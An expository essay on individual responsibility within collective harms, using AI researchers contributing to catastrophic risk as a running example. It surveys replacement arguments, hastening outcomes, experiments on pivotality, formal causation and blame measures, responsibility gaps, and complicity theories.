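
In the chicken market, other customers make up for an estimated 24% of purchases that disappear. This figure follows from the estimate that a million extra purchases add only about 760,000 birds. Replacement at that rate weakens the case against buying chicken but does not come close to defeating it.

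### "If I don't, someone else will"

People often use this excuse as if it were a single fact. In 2016, members of parliament wanted to stop British arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would rapidly fill the space, and would do so with fewer scruples. His reply contained a prediction about whether a replacement would come, another about how soon, and a third about how the replacement would behave. For a researcher deciding whether to take a post, the excuse involves at least four claims:

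1. Someone else will fill the post.
2. The replacement will do work that is just as dangerous.
3. The replacement will start just as soon.
4. Hiring the replacement will have the same effect on rival laboratories as hiring her.

Each can be true, false or partly true. The table shows how many expected victims a researcher adds by joining under various assumptions, starting from 80,000 if nobody else would have taken her place.

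| What would happen if she declined | Expected victims added by her joining |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes her place | 80,000 |
| There is a 99% chance that an equally dangerous researcher takes her place | 800 |
| The same, but the replacement would add 10% less risk than she does | 8,720 |
| The same, but the replacement would add 20% more risk than she does | −15,040 |
| An equal is certain to take her place, but starts three months late in a 20-year project | 1,000 |
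| An equal is certain to take her place at once, but there is a 5% chance that only hiring her would lead a rival to add another such post | 4,000 |

The second row is the simplest version of the excuse. If an equal would replace her 99% of the time, she makes a difference in only 1% of cases, so the expected deaths fall to 80,000 × 0.01 = 800. At $5,000 a life, she could offset her career by giving $100,000 a year for 40 years, a total of $4 million instead of $400 million. But 800 expected deaths is still a great many, and the figure depends heavily on the estimated replacement rate. It is 8,000 at 90% replacement and 80 at 99.9%.

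The third row matters because laboratories try to hire the best applicant. If the first choice is better at the work than the second, and better work brings the danger closer, the second would add less risk than the first. Even a 10% gap between them matters more than the 1% chance that the post stays empty. The fourth row shows Johnson's argument, and its value is negative because the first choice now protects people by joining. The argument may sometimes be correct, as when a careful researcher keeps out a reckless one. But it is a convenient belief about oneself, and it needs evidence about the other applicants.

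Even if somebody fills the post, the field may still shrink. A replacement from another laboratory in the same field leaves a vacancy there. The field keeps its size only if somebody eventually joins from outside, and a manager who has never had trouble filling a vacancy may know very little about whether that happens.

A limited supply of replacements can't excuse everyone at once either. Suppose 500 suitable people are waiting outside the field and each researcher adds the same amount of risk. If one researcher leaves, somebody replaces her and the risk stays the same. If 5,000 leave, only 500 are replaced, so the field shrinks by 4,500. That prevents 360 million expected deaths, or 72,000 for each person who left.

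Expected harm therefore still matters in some cases of replacement. If at least 500 others leave, nobody remains to replace her. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that, her departure prevents 0.10 × 80,000 = 8,000 deaths in expectation. Venkatesh's conclusion that the expected difference is zero holds for George because another chemist is certain to be available. It holds for a whole profession only if enough replacements would remain after a mass refusal.

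Even when all four claims are true, the fact that someone else would have done the same thing may not excuse a person. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in the Enron fraud, said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the argument to defending a murder on the ground that another killer was available. On Parfit's later view, whether Fastow acted wrongly depends partly on what he intended and why he went along. Someone who believes that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences can judge what he did without knowing whether another accountant would have done it.

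### Bringing the outcome forward

Every murder victim would have died eventually anyway. Parfit wrote in the 1988 draft that "killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life". On that view, shooting a healthy 30-year-old is wrong because it brings his death forward by perhaps 50 years. The same measure applies to a catastrophe that people can't prevent but can hasten or delay.

Suppose the catastrophe is certain and someone makes it happen one day earlier. Each of the 8 billion people alive loses a day, which comes to 8 billion person-days, or

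8,000,000,000 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 22 million person-years.

The loss from one day is about 22 million person-years, equivalent to about 550,000 early deaths if each takes away 40 years of life. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening rather than being certain, the expected loss is about 2.2 million person-years, or 55,000 such deaths.

One researcher might not hasten the outcome by a whole day. Suppose that the joint work takes 10,000 people 20 years and that its speed is proportional to their number. Without her, and with nobody in her place, it would take about 17.5 hours longer. In expectation, those hours are worth 1.6 million person-years, or 40,000 deaths, even if she has no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. If an equal replaces her after three months, the delay shrinks to about 13 minutes. That is still worth 20,000 person-years, or 500 deaths. (Large projects rarely speed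 up in proportion to their staff, so these figures may be too high.)

Losing 13 minutes can be a serious loss when it happens to everyone alive, and Parfit's comparison between a year for one person and a minute for each of a million applies here too. Delay can also be worth more than the time itself, because people may use it to make the work safer. If one extra day lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in a million in this way, it would save a further 8,000 lives in expectation. Venkatesh makes a similar point about climate change, where slowing emissions may reduce the harm even if people eventually burn just as much fuel.

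The work can also bring its benefits sooner. In the running case, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe. If successful AI would prevent 60,000 deaths a day, getting it a day earlier would save 54,000 lives in expectation, roughly cancelling the expected loss from an earlier catastrophe. So the timing argument doesn't always favour delay, but "it would have happened anyway" still leaves out something important unless the outcome would have happened at the same time.

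### How people behave when they expect not to matter

Economists have tested whether people are more willing to cause harm when they expect it to happen anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) had 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, choose whether to have mice killed for money. The 124 who decided alone could each take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. Before choosing, they read a description of the killing and watched a video of it.

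The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group would do. Each could again take €10 or nothing, but if anyone in the group took the money, all eight of its mice would die. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% chose the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group lost all its mice.

The rule accounts for most of the extra deaths. If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, the chance of all eight refusing the money would have been 0.54^8, or less than 1%. The share who took the money rose by almost 13 percentage points, a statistically significant but not enormous increase, and this is the evidence that people behave differently when they may not be pivotal.

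Taking the money was also strongly associated with believing that one was unlikely to be pivotal. Half of the participants put the chance that all seven others had refused at 10% or less. At exactly 10%, taking the money would kill 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 mice in expectation, only slightly fewer than the one mouse at stake for a person deciding alone. But given how people actually chose, the chance was about 0.2%. Most participants therefore overestimated their chance of being pivotal, and had a stronger excuse for taking the money than they realised. Even among those who were certain that they weren't pivotal, 17.9% turned down the money.

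People stated these beliefs just after choosing, so they may have been justifying themselves. Falk and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, where participants could keep €10 or give it up so that a charity for children with cancer would receive €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if all eight gave up their money. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. Outsiders who only read the instructions gave similar estimates of the chance of being pivotal. When the groups played again, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

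In a third version, the members of each group chose one after another and could see whether anyone had already destroyed the donation. Overall, 72.1% kept the money. Once one person in a group had kept it, about 95% of those who chose later did too. Only two of the 30 groups made a donation.

Falk and colleagues connect their results with the excuse that someone else would do it, but their groups are closer to the two shooters than to George, because nobody in them took a place that another person would otherwise have filled. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested replacement more directly, in situations where a competitor might make a deal that a more conscientious person had turned down. A 2017 version of the paper reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly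 when there was no such norm. The 2023 article reports only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. If a norm does limit it, researchers' willingness to say that someone else would do the work may depend partly on whether their profession already considers the work wrong.

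## Formal measures of an individual's causal responsibility

A person can seem to be a cause of something that would have happened without her. Each of Parfit's two shooters seems to have helped kill the victim, and each researcher in an overstaffed field could seem to have helped cause a catastrophe. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define this kind of contribution exactly, and some have quantified it.

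### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, use a real shooting to show where this but-for test fails. Three police marksmen fired at a barrister who had aimed a gun at officers during a siege at his London house. The post-mortem found wounds to his brain, heart and liver, each enough to kill him. If any one of the shots had not been fired, he would still have died from the other two, so by the but-for test none of the three caused his death.

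Without the shot to the heart, he would not have died in exactly the way he did. But Lagnado and colleagues point out that people want to know who caused his death, not who caused its precise details.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a better test, associated with H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law* and with Richard Wright, who named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set." An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of things that actually happened and that together were enough to guarantee the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act.

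Suppose that eleven committee members all vote for a candidate who needs six votes. To test whether Anna's vote was a cause:

1. Take her vote and any five of the others.
2. These six votes guarantee the victory, however the other five members vote. The set is therefore sufficient.
3. Remove Anna's vote. The remaining five votes no longer guarantee the victory, because everyone else might vote against. Her vote was therefore necessary to the set.

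The same reasoning works for all eleven voters, so each vote was a cause. If the candidate had won 6–5, only the six votes in her favour would have been causes.

In the running case, suppose that it takes 6,000 researchers to create the danger and all 10,000 take part. Any group of 6,000 is enough, and each researcher is a necessary member of many such groups. All 10,000 are therefore causes of the danger, but a willing applicant who was never hired is not.

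The test requires care when one cause preempts another. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes two assassins who both fire at a victim. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second misses. Either shot would have been enough on its own, so a test that considers only who fired can't distinguish the assassins. The test must also consider which bullet hit to show that only the first shot was a cause.

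### Structural causal models

A structural causal model represents such details with variables, which describe what may or may not happen, and equations, which describe how each variable depends on others. In a simple model of the siege, each marksman shoots if the police command has told him to be ready and the barrister aims his gun. The barrister dies if at least one marksman shoots. To see what would have happened if the first marksman had been distracted, we set his variable to "doesn't shoot", leave the other equations unchanged and work out the result. The other two marksmen still shoot, so the barrister still dies.

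The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models to loosen the but-for test. In their definition, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some suitable contingency, even one that didn't occur. Each marksman's shot was a cause because, if the other two had held their fire, whether the barrister lived would have depended on it. Philosophers still disagree about which contingencies are suitable.

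Who counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If the model records only who threw, nothing distinguishes the two children, and both count as causes. If it also records whose rock hit, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's didn't. The bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws, so only she is a cause.

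### One divided by k plus one

All these tests give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, thought that something was missing, since a voter seems more responsible for a 6–5 victory than for an 11–0 victory. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the act pivotal. An act that isn't a cause at all scores 0.

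In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter became pivotal, so each voter scores 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already pivotal and scores 1. Each of the three marksmen scores 1/3, and the barrister, who would have lived if he hadn't aimed his gun, scores 1.

The table gives the scores in the running case when all 10,000 researchers take part.

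| Researchers the danger needs | Others who would have to stay away (k) | Score for each researcher | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 1/10,000 | 1 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 1/4,001 | about 2.5 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |

The score measures how close a person came to being pivotal, not their share of a total. The scores add up to 1 only in the first row, where any single researcher would have been enough. Multiplying 1/4,001 by the 800 million expected victims would assign about 200,000 to each researcher and 2 billion to all of them together. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

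Even as a measure of closeness, the score is crude, because it counts changes without considering how likely they are. Suppose the danger needs 6,000 of 10,000 researchers, and one of them is certain that all her colleagues will take part. The expected harm from her taking part is zero, but she still scores 1/4,001. The score is also very sensitive to a single surplus colleague. If the danger needs all 10,000 researchers, hiring one more cuts everyone's score from 1 to 1/2.

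Replacement affects the score differently from surplus. Suppose that the danger needs all 10,000 posts filled, and that an equally able person will take a researcher's post if she declines it. Her choice then makes no difference to the danger. But the replacement didn't take the post, and Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold that fact fixed, as we did with Billy's rock. The danger then depends on her, so she scores 1. A stricter version of the definition rules out far-fetched contingencies, and a willing replacement who ignores a vacancy may be one of them. We would then have to imagine that he was never available, which is one change, so she would score 1/2. Either way she is a cause of the danger, even though someone else would have taken her place.

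### What the agent believed

A doctor may cause a patient's death by prescribing a drug whose dangers he could not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, separate from the degree of responsibility. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But if each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

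Suppose a researcher expects everyone else to take part and thinks the danger is equally likely to require any number of researchers from 1 to 10,000. Her degree of blame for the danger is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000, which is about 0.00098. This is almost ten times her chance of being pivotal, 0.0001, because it also counts cases where she would have been pivotal if fewer others had taken part.

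It matters whose beliefs we use, and when. If the medical literature clearly described the drug's side effects, a lawyer will argue for using the beliefs the doctor should have had. Beliefs also change after the event. If spraying a field with insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and he then catches one, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spray. Similarly, if each researcher opens a separate route to catastrophe with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and a catastrophe happens, the chance that it came by any particular researcher's route is about 1 in 10,000.

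Chockler and Halpern make clear that these numbers don't measure moral blame. President Truman was, in their sense, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But to judge whether he acted wrongly, one would also have to consider his alternatives and their likely results.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) measures an agent's blameworthiness by how much her act raised the probability of the outcome compared with something else she could have done, with a reduction if the alternative would have been a heavy burden on her. On this measure, fishermen who correctly expect one another to overfish may each get much less than an equal share of the blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this "somewhat disconcerting", and Friedenberg and Halpern later divided the group's blame among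 its members to avoid it.

### Where the scores go wrong

People who contribute very different amounts can get the same score. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that collapses under any load above 999 pounds. It falls after one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another adds 100. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but their own formula gives each a 1, since the porch would have survived either load alone. Intuitively, the person who left 900 pounds is more responsible.

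They suggest fixing this by dividing the weight of a person's contribution by that weight plus the smallest weight of other contributions that would have to change. But no other contribution has to change here, so the scores are 900/900 and 100/100, which are still equal. The fix would work if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, because either load alone would then be enough to collapse it and the scores would be 900/1,000 and 100/1,000.

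The formula also doesn't distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election from one of the winning hundred in a 100–99 election. Both score 1, although the voter in the larger election can say that others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern thought the Shapley value might capture the difference.

A deeper problem, which Lagnado and colleagues note, is that what counts as one change depends on how one builds the model. Suppose that the 10,000 researchers work in ten equal laboratories and the danger requires 6,000 people. If researchers can only leave one by one, each scores 1/4,001. But if the model also allows a whole laboratory to close in one step, closing four of the others makes a researcher pivotal, so her score rises to 1/5 even though her work is the same. Perhaps closing a laboratory really is easier than persuading a thousand people to resign separately, but the formula provides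 no way to decide this.

### The obedient gang

Halpern and Pearl have revised their definition of causation several times. Beckers rejects the version that Halpern now prefers, partly because of an example by Rosenberg and Glymour. In the example, a gang leader orders his men to join him in a murder. They obey, and all of them shoot the victim at the same moment, when any one of the bullets would have been enough to kill.

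On the revised definition, only the leader is a cause of the death. If he had not taken part, nobody else would have, and the victim would have lived. To show that a follower was a cause, we would have to imagine both the follower and the leader holding their fire. But the leader holding his fire would have been enough to save the victim, so under the definition, the change to the follower's act is superfluous. Rosenberg and Glymour call the result "morally intolerable". It would be just as hard to accept that the founder of a dangerous research field was the only cause of a catastrophe because everyone else had followed her into it.

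The NESS test handles the gang easily, because each follower's shot was sufficient on its own. But it can give the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose the faster assassin doesn't fire and the slower one kills the victim. Because the faster assassin doesn't fire, his bullet doesn't hit, which allows the second bullet to hit and kill the victim. If causation passes along such chains, the man who held his fire caused the death. Beckers therefore adds the condition that an act is a cause only if some alternative act would not have caused the outcome by the same route or by part of it. Firing would have killed the victim by part of that route, so holding fire doesn't count as a cause.

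Beckers requires both causation and a condition about beliefs for responsibility. An agent who causes an outcome is responsible for it if she believed that she could have made it less likely, or that she could have made herself less likely to cause it without making the outcome more likely. The second possibility covers a member of a firing squad who is sure that the others will shoot. He can't save the prisoner, but he can avoid being one of the killers. Beckers thinks it would be unacceptable if nobody were responsible when everyone on the squad expected the rest to fire.

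Beckers's degree of responsibility has a part for each possibility:

degree = increase in the chance of the outcome + α × increase in the chance of causing it.

The second part counts as zero if it would be negative. For example, a researcher might be certain that it takes only 6,000 people to create the danger and that all her colleagues will take part. Her joining leaves the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so the first part is 0. But it raises the chance that she is one of the causes of a catastrophe from 0 to 10%. If the catastrophe happens, her degree of responsibility is 0.10α. Someone who created the whole 10% risk alone would have a degree of 0.10 + 0.10α.

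The surplus researcher's responsibility therefore depends on α, the weight given to causing a harm as opposed to making it more likely. Beckers leaves its value open. The researcher has no responsibility if α is 0, and half as much as someone who caused the harm alone if α is 1. Someone who cares only about consequences will set α at 0, and nothing in the formula favors another value. The argument for a higher value is the firing squad example, which will persuade only people who already think the marksman should refuse.

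### How people assign blame

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments follow the Chockler–Halpern formula. In an early experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, people played in teams with three virtual players and then assigned credit for wins or blame for losses. The team's result depended on the sum of the players' scores, the weakest player or the best player. People's judgments correlated strongly with the formula. But all the players had the same role, so people might have just been dividing the blame by the number who failed.

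*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) gave team members different roles to separate these explanations. In the first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about four chefs in a cooking contest. Two made starters, one made the main dish and one made the dessert. The team needed at least one good starter, a good main dish and a good dessert. In the second experiment, 61 students in London judged a clicking game with the same structure. The table shows how much blame people gave to one of the failed starter chefs, or to the player in the equivalent role.

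| Who succeeded | Score by the formula | Average blame, contest (7-point scale) | Average blame, game (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The other starter chef | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| The main-dish chef | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| The main-dish and dessert chefs | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

The starter chef got clearly less blame when the other starter was good and his own wasn't needed, and the most blame when only his failure kept the team from succeeding. If people had been dividing blame by the number of failures, it should not have mattered which of the other chefs succeeded. But contrary to the formula, the main-dish chef's success on its own made no significant difference. The effects were also smaller than the formula suggests. A player two changes away from being pivotal still got more than four-fifths of the rating of a pivotal player.

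People also blamed the main-dish and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs when all four failed, even though the formula gives everyone 1/3. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people consider how many ways there are for someone to become pivotal. The dessert chef would have been pivotal if the main dish and either of the two starters had been good, which gives two ways. A starter chef would have been pivotal in only one way. Their revised formula replaces k with

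1 ÷ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + ...),

where each n is the number of changes needed along one path. For the dessert chef this is 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so his score rises to 1/2.

A third experiment, with 40 Americans, tested the revision on a team that succeeded only if player D did, along with either C or both A and B. When everyone failed, the revised scores were 1/3 for A and B, 1/2 for C and 0.6 for D. The average ratings, on a scale of about 20 points, followed the predicted order, with 13.00 for A, 13.35 for B, 15.35 for C and 19.25 for D.

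The revision fits teams of four but can't be right for large groups. In the 11–0 vote, there are 252 ways to choose the five voters who switch, so each voter's revised score is about 0.98, almost the same as in a 6–5 vote. With 10,000 researchers and a threshold of 6,000, there are so many possible combinations that each researcher would score almost 1. Nobody has shown that people judge members of large groups this way.

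Lagnado and colleagues later proposed that people also consider how important someone seemed before anybody acted. A new experiment supported this model, and their work suggests that people will hold several team members fully responsible for the same result instead of dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among them. But the experiments in *Finding fault* concern people who tried and failed at harmless tasks, so they reveal little about how people would judge someone who knowingly added to a danger.

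### When nobody is responsible, or several people are

Computer scientists who study collective decisions often use a stricter criterion than any of these. A person is counterfactually responsible for a harm if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. A decision procedure has a responsibility gap if it can lead to a harm for which nobody is responsible in this sense. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a procedure as allowing diffusion of responsibility if it can end with at least two people responsible.

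*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, knowing what the earlier factories chose. Factory 1 chooses between lakes A and B, then Factory 2 between B and C, then Factory 3 between A and C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. The aim is to save the fish in all three lakes.

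| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Result | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | fish die | Factory 3, which could have chosen C |
| A | B | C | all survive | |
| A | C | A or C | fish die | nobody |
| B | B | A or C | fish die | nobody |
| B | C | A | all survive | |
| B | C | C | fish die | Factory 3, which could have chosen A |

Four of the six harmful endings fall into the gap. On the path that starts with A and C, Factory 2's choice doomed the fish. But choosing B would not have guaranteed their survival, because Factory 3 could still have chosen A. (Another definition, "seeing to it", makes Factory 2 responsible here because it removed the last chance of a good outcome.)

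If one company controls Factories 2 and 3, the gap disappears. Whatever Factory 1 does, the company can send the remaining waste to the two unused lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Putting Factories 1 and 2 under one company doesn't close the gap, since Factory 3 can still spoil any plan the company makes.

Changing the order of decisions can also close a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a salsa team of Ann, Bob and Charles, who can compete only if Ann's costume matches the colour of at least one of the men's. If they all choose at once, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible. But no order works when a prisoner's life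 depends on both a clemency board and a governor agreeing to spare him. If the first to decide refuses, nobody is responsible for his death, because the first could not have guaranteed his survival by agreeing and the second can't overrule the refusal.

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) studied yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows all the earlier choices. A procedure has no gaps if somebody is responsible whichever way the decision goes, and they proved that the only such procedures are "elected dictatorships". In these, every path reaches a point where one person can guarantee either answer. The result fails if there is a third option, because someone may then be able to block each outcome without being able to impose any. An earlier theorem by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees concerns people who all rank options at once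 by fixed criteria. If such a procedure has no gaps and doesn't make different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome, it must be a dictatorship.

These theorems still allow some safe procedures without a dictator. If someone must be responsible only for the harmful outcome, it is enough that somebody can always prevent it. For example, if fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory can prevent the deaths. This leaves no responsibility gap, but responsibility is diffused across the two factories.

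Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion as a fault, because each factory may pollute and blame the other, but Mohsen and Naumov treat much the same thing as a safeguard. Their "k-oversight" requires at least k agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome, so that one can prevent the harm if others fail. They proved that if some distribution of control achieves this, then k agents are enough, and that a computer can find such a distribution efficiently. The property is useful only if the agents use their power. With two-oversight, for example, nobody prevents the harm if each person waits for the other to intervene.

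Checking a given procedure for gaps or diffusion can be much harder. Jiang and Naumov considered procedures that are described by a compact logical formula and have each person act once, in a fixed order. Even for these procedures, no efficient general method of checking exists unless widely believed conjectures about computation are false. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, which places both problems above the class NP.

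Whether a group has a responsibility gap also depends on the definition of responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) distinguishes active responsibility, for bringing an outcome about, from passive responsibility, for allowing it when one could have prevented it. It takes a third kind, contributive responsibility, from Braham and van Hees. Anyone who was part of a coalition that brought the outcome about has this kind. If it takes 6,000 researchers to create the danger and all 10,000 take part, no researcher is actively or passively responsible, but all 10,000 are contributively responsible. If it takes all 10,000, each is passively responsible too.

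A regulator with the power to stop the project at the last moment would close the counterfactual gap in either case, because it could always prevent the danger. The regulator would then be answerable for the catastrophe, but its presence would not make any surplus researcher among the 10,000 counterfactually responsible.

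## Wrongdoing by taking part in what a group does

A researcher can be one of the causes of a catastrophe that would have happened without her, but knowing this doesn't settle whether she should take the job. If she considers only what her refusal would change, she may find no reason to refuse. Several philosophers think she should also consider what she would be joining.

### The bombing of Dresden

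The best-known view of this kind comes from Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000). His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 crewmen in 1,000 aircraft caused a firestorm that probably killed 35,000 civilians and did nothing to bring victory closer. (O'Hare's *Was Dresden a war crime* gives 772 bombers and 25,000 deaths.) The same number of people would have died if one plane had not flown, so each crewman could say that he made no difference.

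In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000), Kutz warns of a responsibility gap if people answer only for the effects they individually produce. Under his alternative, the Complicity Principle, a person is accountable for a harm that others cause if she intentionally participates in causing it, whatever difference she makes. She participates if she acts with the intention of doing her part in a joint project. In Nefsky's example, a person who fills a bucket with water is taking part in building a sandcastle only if she fills it to help with the building, and not, say, to pour it over a friend's head. Kutz calls each participant an "inclusive author" of what the group does, meaning that she can truthfully say "we did it".

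A crewman who intends to do his part in the raid is accountable for the civilian deaths it causes, even if he didn't want them, because people are also accountable for the unintended consequences of their joint actions. In the same way, a researcher who means to help her laboratory build powerful AI would be accountable for a catastrophe that nobody there intended.

A person can be accountable for a harm without having done anything wrong. In another of Kutz's examples, two friends have a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, because it was her picnic too, but she did nothing wrong. A defender of Kutz can reply that she had no reason to expect the damage, and that someone who expects a joint action to do harm ought to stay out of it. Nefsky thinks that people's intuitions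 about this will differ. Someone who knows that staying out would save nobody may not see why it matters so much whether she is one of the harm's authors. She might prefer not to owe anyone an apology, but that is a concern about herself and not about the victims.

Nefsky also doubts that a useless act can be a "part" at all. A torturer might agree to turn the dial for $50 only after satisfying himself that one turn changes nothing. It is odd to say he intends to do his part in the torture, since he thinks his turn contributes nothing to it. Kutz sometimes suggests that an act can count as someone's part because of what it expresses. But then a person with a pint of water for the thirsty men could participate just as well by keeping the pint and holding up a supportive banner. This objection seems stronger for the torturers than for Dresden. A crewman who drops bombs on a burning city is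 clearly doing part of the bombing, even if the city would have burned without him.

### People who share no plan

Kutz's principle works fairly well inside a single firm. An employee may care only about her salary, but Kutz allows intentions to be implicit in behaviour, and most of what she does at work makes sense only as a contribution to the firm's product. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers another explanation, that a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the organisation's norms.

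The case is harder if the 10,000 researchers work for ten competing firms of 1,000 people each, and creating the danger takes 6,000 people. The staff of each firm want to beat the other nine, so they aren't taking part in a project shared by all ten. Each researcher does take part in what her own firm does, but the danger would exist without that firm, so the firm can now use the excuse that she used before.

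Whether the rivals are participants in a shared project depends on how broadly we describe what they are doing. They may read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so one could say they share a larger project, such as advancing the field. The Dresden crews were following the same orders however we describe what they did.

Kutz (2010) accepts in *Problematic Accountability* that the usual basis for his principle is missing when pollution comes from many people who are not acting together, as it often does. Levine gives the example of drivers on the motorway around Washington, where everyone drives too fast and at least one person dies every day. The drivers have no joint project, and a driver who slowed down would make the road slightly more dangerous.

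### Adding to what does the damage

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a participation view in 2020 that doesn't require a shared plan. As Nefsky describes it, a person participates in causing an outcome if she adds to an underlying quantity and enough others also add to it that it causes the outcome. For climate change, the quantity is greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. A person has a reason not to act if acting would make her a participant in a group that harms people, and a reason to act if the group benefits them. Researchers at rival firms would belong to the same group if they all added to the same dangerous body of technical knowledge.

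Nefsky replied in 2023 with cases in which a person adds to the quantity but her contribution is obviously useless. In one, three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One walker has a $5 note, another has a $10 note, and the third has only a quarter. The two notes buy three bars. Adding the quarter doesn't buy another, whether one or both of the other walkers pay. On the participation view, the third walker still has a moral reason to put in her quarter, because she would be adding to the money that feeds the hikers. Nefsky finds this implausible. She compares this to asking someone with no money to hold the bars for a moment before the hikers eat them, so that he can take part too.

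In the other case, two villains are raising the water level in a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A passer-by gets into the water to save him. Her body raises the level by an amount too small to matter, so on the participation view she joins the villains in drowning him. She may still be right to go in, since her reason to save him could be stronger than her reason to stay out. But it is hard to believe that the water she displaces gives her even a weak reason to stay out.

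The view also has trouble accounting for how much each person contributes. If any addition makes someone a participant, a person with a pint of water can participate by giving one drop and drinking the rest. Likewise, a researcher who worked on the project for an afternoon would be as much a participant as one who spent her career on it, so the view gives the career researcher no reason to do less of the work unless she stops altogether.

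This view also gives people the same reason to act whether or not they can still affect the outcome. Nefsky imagines that Bill Gates has installed a perfectly reliable machine that will top up the water cart before it leaves for the desert. The thirsty men will get a full ration even if nobody donates, yet the view implies that each person has as strong a reason to donate as before. In 2022 Wieland revised the view so that the reason grows stronger as the group becomes more likely to cause the outcome. That makes the reason strongest when the outcome is inevitable, which is the wrong result if the aim is to explain how people can prevent harm.

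### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own proposal is that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the conditions. An act can help to cause an outcome if, at the time of acting:

1. The outcome might fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in that way.
2. The outcome might occur at least partly because enough people do.

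Asker illustrates this with passengers scooping water out of a sinking ship with buckets. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start automatically before it is too late, scooping is superfluous. The passengers may still be the ones who save the ship, but it would not have sunk without them. If there are no such pumps, whether the ship sinks may depend on how many people scoop, so each passenger can help even if no single bucket makes the difference.

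The same conditions apply to harmful outcomes. The table compares Nefsky's account with expected harm in a version of the running case where the danger requires 6,000 researchers and nobody replaces a researcher who stays away.

| What the other researchers will do | Can she help to cause the danger? | Expected victims from her joining |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,999 are certain to take part | No | 0 |
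| Anywhere from 5,000 to 6,999 will take part, each number being equally likely | Yes | 400,000 |
| A vote in parliament will leave either 1,000 or 9,000 of them in the field | Yes | 0 |

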